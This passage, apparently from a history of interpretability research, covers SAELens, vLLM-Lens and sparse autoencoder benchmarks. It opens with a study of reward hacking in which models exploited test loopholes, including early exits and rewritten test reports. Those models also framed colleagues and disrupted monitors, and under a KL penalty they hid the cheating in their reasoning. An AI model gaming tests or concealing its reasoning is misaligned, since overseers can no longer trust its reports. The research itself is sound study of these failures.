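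They trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion, on difficult programming problems. The models earned a reward when their code passed the tests. The researchers left three loopholes open. A program could return an object that tests as equal to any answer, exit with a success signal before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report.

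In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In another, they did not mention the loopholes in the instructions, but had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. For comparison, they trained other copies with the loopholes closed.

Under most training settings, all four models learned to cheat when the instructions described the loopholes. When the knowledge came only from the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but both GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows the misalignment of the Olmo models in the second version, with two training runs each. The overall score matches a simple average of six tests. Frame Colleague, the test with the highest rates, gives the model a chance to frame a co-worker.

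| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The misalignment was real but narrow. In the first run, Frame Colleague alone contributed almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The smaller Olmo model also drifted towards misalignment when it had no loopholes to exploit, so its increase is less certain than the larger model's. For two of the four models, the invented documents raised the misalignment score before any practice on coding problems, which Anthropic had not seen. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have come from reading about cheating.

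A misconfiguration produced a third version, in which models received both the documents and the instructions. All four cheated, and one run of the smaller Olmo model scored 71% on Frame Colleague. The largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

The most surprising result involved a common training setting, the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. Training with it aims to maximise

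average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, KL measures how much their outputs differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at zero, Olmo 32B tended to discuss the cheat openly in its written reasoning. With β at 0.02, it still learned to cheat but more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly. It also showed less misalignment. The researchers suggested that it might have memorised the cheat without reasoning about it. If companies' own training has a similar effect, a setting meant to keep models stable could make their reasoning less useful to people monitoring them.

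*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later study by Yudelson and Ivanov, found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the largest GPT-OSS model on more varied tasks, with no invented documents and no KL penalty. Both models learned to cheat often, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi already sometimes failed before training. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the largest GPT-OSS is the only model they share. When Golechha and colleagues' instructions described the loopholes, practice on the coding problems barely increased that model's misalignment, although the invented documents alone had raised its score. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents may teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character, but they acknowledge that their own training may have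 been too weak.

Like Bloom's gridworld research, the experiment used convenient models to learn about systems that were harder to study. Golechha and colleagues were more explicit about when such lessons should apply to those systems. They wanted the misbehaviour to arise in a way that could plausibly happen in a real company's training.

### vLLM-Lens

Bloom's team also continued to build tools. Cooney developed vLLM-Lens, which adds white-box methods to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly. The team wanted it because some of the behaviour the team studied had appeared only in very large models, which existing interpretability tools ran slowly or not at all. The credits on the tool's PyPI page attribute the original idea for part of the design to Black and do not mention Bloom.

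vLLM gets much of its speed by processing many requests together. This complicates interpretability, because a researcher may want to record activations for one request and change them for another. vLLM-Lens keeps track of which tokens belong to which request, applies each operation only to those tokens, and returns the recorded activations with the model's answer.

In *vLLM-Lens*, the developers tested their tool's speed by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and recording the activations at one layer for every token. The tool was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Transformers library and 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight, another interpretability tool. It was 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, the package Bloom helped maintain in 2023. Recording the activations made the new tool about 20% slower than vLLM alone. In a separate test, it ran three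 lie-detection probes over 371 examples on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes.

The developers ran the speed comparison on the same computing cluster for which they had optimised vLLM-Lens, so the figures may overstate its speed advantage. They also tested an unreleased version of nnsight, which was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one graphics processor, but vLLM-Lens was 1.9 times as fast on four. Its lasting advantage is therefore probably that it can handle very large models across several machines. But it is less flexible than TransformerLens and nnsight, because researchers can read and change only the residual stream unless they extend the code.

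Neuronpedia (2026) now has its own tool built on vLLM, interp-engine, which gives access to 34 kinds of location inside a model.

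## How SAELens and Decode Research continued

SAELens already had a second maintainer, David Chanin, when Bloom left for AISI. Chanin packaged the code in April 2024, and that month the official download page on PyPI, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, named him beside Bloom, with his name spelled "David Channin".

The list of maintainers does not reliably show who does the work. In December 2025, Decode Research still listed Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin as maintainers on the front page of the code repository. By then, Bloom had been at AISI for at least seven months and Tigges had left Decode.

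### Who publishes new versions, and how often

SAELens publishes new versions automatically once a maintainer accepts a change, so the release notes are more informative than the dates. For September and October 2025, Decode Research's *Releases* (2025) credits Chanin as co-author of several changes and Duong with line-by-line suggestions on others. Lin helped with one, and neither Bloom nor Tigges appears. The notes don't name everyone who wrote code, so Bloom may have contributed, but there is no sign that the library depended on him.

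The release dates do show a slowdown around the time he moved. These are the counts from piwheels' *SAE Lens* list, without test versions:

| Period | New versions |
| --- | --- |
| April to June 2024 | 39 |
| July to September 2024 | 39 |
| October to December 2024 | 36 |
| January to March 2025 | 12 |
| April to June 2025 | 15 |

The drop began in December 2024, when only three versions came out. Bloom's departure could explain it, but so could the library's age. A new library needs many small corrections (four versions came out on 22 October 2024 alone), and each one counts as much here as a major feature.

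SAELens releases continued, with the longest pause lasting about a month, just before version 6 in July 2025. DepScope's *SAE Lens* page showed 239 versions by 1 May 2026, when the latest was 6.43.0. Between July 2025 and that date, releases averaged roughly nine a month, about twice the rate in the first half of 2025. It is uncertain whether the pace held through the rest of 2026.

The code stayed under Bloom's personal account until about October 2025. On 27 October, Decode Research updated the library's links to point to its own account, and the next day it changed the settings for publishing to PyPI. Decode's main library had therefore been in the account of someone who worked for the British government for at least six months. It was odd to leave it there for so long, but this does not seem to have caused any trouble.

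### Version 6

The largest change to the library, version 6, came after Bloom had joined AISI. Its first test release appeared on 26 April 2025, and the full release followed on 14 July after four more test releases. Meanwhile, the maintainers kept fixing version 5.

The SAELens migration guide describes two separations, the first between types of SAE. Earlier versions had one long list of settings for every type, even though a setting that matters for one type may be irrelevant to another. A TopK SAE, for example, needs a setting for the fixed number of latents it keeps active. A JumpReLU SAE activates a latent only above a learned threshold, so it needs a starting value for the threshold. In version 6, each type has its own code and settings, and users can add new types without rewriting the rest.

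Second, the maintainers separated training an SAE from running a language model. An SAE only needs lists of numbers, but the old training code was written for numbers that came from text. After the change, researchers could train SAEs on image models or on artificial data, which Chanin's later research relied on.

The maintainers also deleted settings that they thought confused new users. Bloom's early example had thirty settings. They removed ghost gradients, which Bloom had used on his GPT-2 SAEs.

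Most existing training scripts needed rewriting. The command for loading an SAE now returned only the SAE instead of three separate objects, but the old form still worked and produced a warning. The changed defaults were easier to miss. The starting threshold for JumpReLU SAEs, for instance, rose from 0.001 to 0.01, so a researcher who had never set it would now train a different SAE. Some faults also took a while to appear, and the maintainers did not fix the conversion of older TopK SAEs until 26 September.

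The new structure made additions easier. In October 2025 the library gained support for training Matryoshka SAEs and resuming interrupted runs. The maintainers also matched their Matryoshka code to that in dictionary_learning, the other library that Karvonen and Rager had used for SAEBench.

### Tigges leaves, and Nanda pays

Decode lost a second researcher in 2025, when Tigges left. Nanda, who had mentored Bloom at MATS, responded by asking Chanin to apply for a grant. In August he funded it in full, paying $6,800 according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page. In a comment on Manifund, Nanda praised Lin's engineering but said he was sad that Tigges, "the main one with a research background", had decided to move on. He thought Chanin could supply the research expertise Lin lacked. He did not say why Tigges left.

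Nanda also wrote that Chanin was "now interested in getting involved". That must refer to Decode as an organisation, because Chanin had already maintained its library for over a year. Chanin has since listed Decode among his affiliations, along with University College London and MATS.

The grant was only $6,800, and Chanin credits EPSRC, a British public research funder, and MATS with supporting his research. SAELens therefore depended heavily on a researcher funded mostly by other sources, much as it had when Bloom wrote the first version at MATS. If that other funding ended, the grant would not keep Chanin working on the library for long.

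### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin's research on SAEs also shaped the library. In 2024 he worked with Bloom and four others on a fault they named feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), they tested whether a latent that seems to represent a concept is active whenever the concept is present. They used the first letters of words as test concepts because the correct answer is always known.

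One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent, number 6510, that responds to tokens beginning with S. The researchers scored such latents by F1, which combines precision *P* (how often the latent is right when it is active) with recall *R* (how many of the correct tokens it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Latent 6510 scored 0.81, where a perfect detector scores 1. It was inactive on the token "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

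To find out where the information about the letter had gone, the researchers trained a linear probe for "starts with S", as Watkins and Bloom had done for GPT-J. Latent 1085 aligned with the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510 did, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Deleting latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect.

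The sparsity penalty makes this more likely. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions *p* and *c*, each of length 1 and at right angles, and the token's activation is *p + c*. An SAE can use one latent for each direction, both with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use a single latent along (*p + c*)/√2, with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the single latent, and the general "starts with S" latent stays off.

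The researchers confirmed the cause by training a small SAE in SAELens on four invented concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. The researchers also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept.

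A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps, and its dashboard would not reveal them, because a dashboard shows the passages where a latent is active.

### Wrong settings and known answers

Chanin next studied the number of latents active per token, which researchers had treated as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that there is a correct number. With too few active latents, an SAE blends concepts that often occur together, because a mixed latent reduces reconstruction error more than a pure one. With too many, it also mixes concepts, but in other ways. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

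An SAE with too few latents in total has a similar problem. In a toy experiment from *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE with one latent mixed two correlated concepts, while an SAE with two separated them perfectly. Real language models probably contain far more concepts than any SAE has latents, so the problem is hard to avoid.

These claims are difficult to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extended SAELens with artificial activations whose contents are known. The standard version has 16,384 invented concepts, each with a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts occur together, and some occur only when a broader one does. For each activation, the program picks a few concepts, adds their directions together and gives the SAE only the sum.

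The best SAE, a Matryoshka type, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes, which learned from labelled examples, averaged 0.974. The SAEs fell short even though every concept in the benchmark was a simple direction, so at least part of the problem is the SAEs themselves. Their defenders often suggest that SAEs fail on language models because real concepts are not simple directions. However, the benchmark is only as realistic as its settings, and its creators acknowledge that they had to guess many of them.

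The benchmark's rankings also depend on how people train the SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that TopK SAEs recovered the concepts best, with an average similarity to the true directions of 0.64 to 0.83, compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best Matryoshka SAEs had reached 0.78 on a slightly different measure.

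In March 2026 Chanin let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve the score. As he described in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Claude repeatedly proposed a change, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. Overnight it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day, with some hints from Chanin, it reached 0.97. Its most original step was to adapt a 2010 algorithm, unknown to Chanin, that refines the latents' values over several passes. Claude also made mistakes, once declaring that an idea had failed when a bug had kept it from running.

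The gains have not clearly carried over to language models. The 2010 method seemed to break on them at the strength that worked best on artificial data, and at lower strengths Chanin could not tell its effect from noise. One reader warned that a system searching directly for higher scores will often find some that are high by luck, and Chanin agreed that this had probably happened. Testing one change properly on a language model can cost more than $1,000 in computing, so Nanda's whole grant would have paid for six tests at most.

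### Neuronpedia beyond SAEs

Lin kept running Neuronpedia and released its code in March 2025, after which he and the site's other contributors worked closely with the large laboratories. That June, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a first collaboration with Anthropic on a tool for circuit tracing, which maps how latents influence one another as a model produces an answer.

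*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) reported two more collaborations. With Anthropic, Lin's team built a demonstration of a Llama model that resists drifting away from its usual assistant character. With Google DeepMind, the team was preparing dashboards for Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million latents across ten Gemma 3 models. Some dashboards were late, and the team expected to finish them by 14 February. The post also described SAELens as "actively developed by David Chanin" and promised to cover it from then on, since the library and the site belonged to one organisation.

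Most of the site's main releases later in 2026 were about other methods:

- **May:** natural language autoencoders, made with Anthropic, which describe an activation in words and then try to rebuild it from the description.
- **June:** a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, in 37 models.
- **July:** the Jacobian Lens, another way of reading activations, which the site improved in October.
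- **August:** interp-engine, the tool built on vLLM.
- **November:** 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

The last of these returned to what Lin had started with in 2023. The site's range of methods also eases the worry that it would tie researchers to SAEs. SAELens, however, is useful only as long as SAEs are. It is unclear whether the laboratories pay for any of this work.

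### Are SAEs worth maintaining?

In 2025 Kantamneni, Nanda and others compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting known concepts, and the probes generally did better. Nanda thus helped write one of the main criticisms of SAEs about six months before he paid for work on SAELens. That December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to understand models completely and would favour work it could test on practical safety problems. One of his examples was research at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

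Chanin accepted the comparison with probes, and his synthetic benchmark reproduced it. He replied that better training might close the gap, and Claude's score of 0.97 shows that this is possible on artificial data. Finding out whether it is also possible on language models requires tests that can detect an improvement, and he found that many existing tests cannot.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, which he had helped to write. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs need to differ by about

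2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, which deletes 50 latents, *s* was 0.021, so the difference had to be at least 0.083. The average score was only 0.094.

That test and spurious correlation removal had a worse fault. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advised researchers to stop using both tests. The fault also weakens Karvonen and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs make spurious correlations harder to remove. When Chanin compared four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures showed reliable differences between them, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

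The audit therefore casts as much doubt on past claims of progress as on past failures. It also doesn't overturn the unfavorable comparison of SAEs with probes, because the most reliable test Chanin found was adapted from Kantamneni and colleagues' own method. That test used 113 datasets, while SAEBench's original probing test used five.

A better argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. Researchers at the large laboratories still use them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant, though its editors asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Demand for the library has also held up. DepScope counted 18,241 downloads in one week in spring 2026, although automated systems that reinstall a package for every test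 probably account for many of them.
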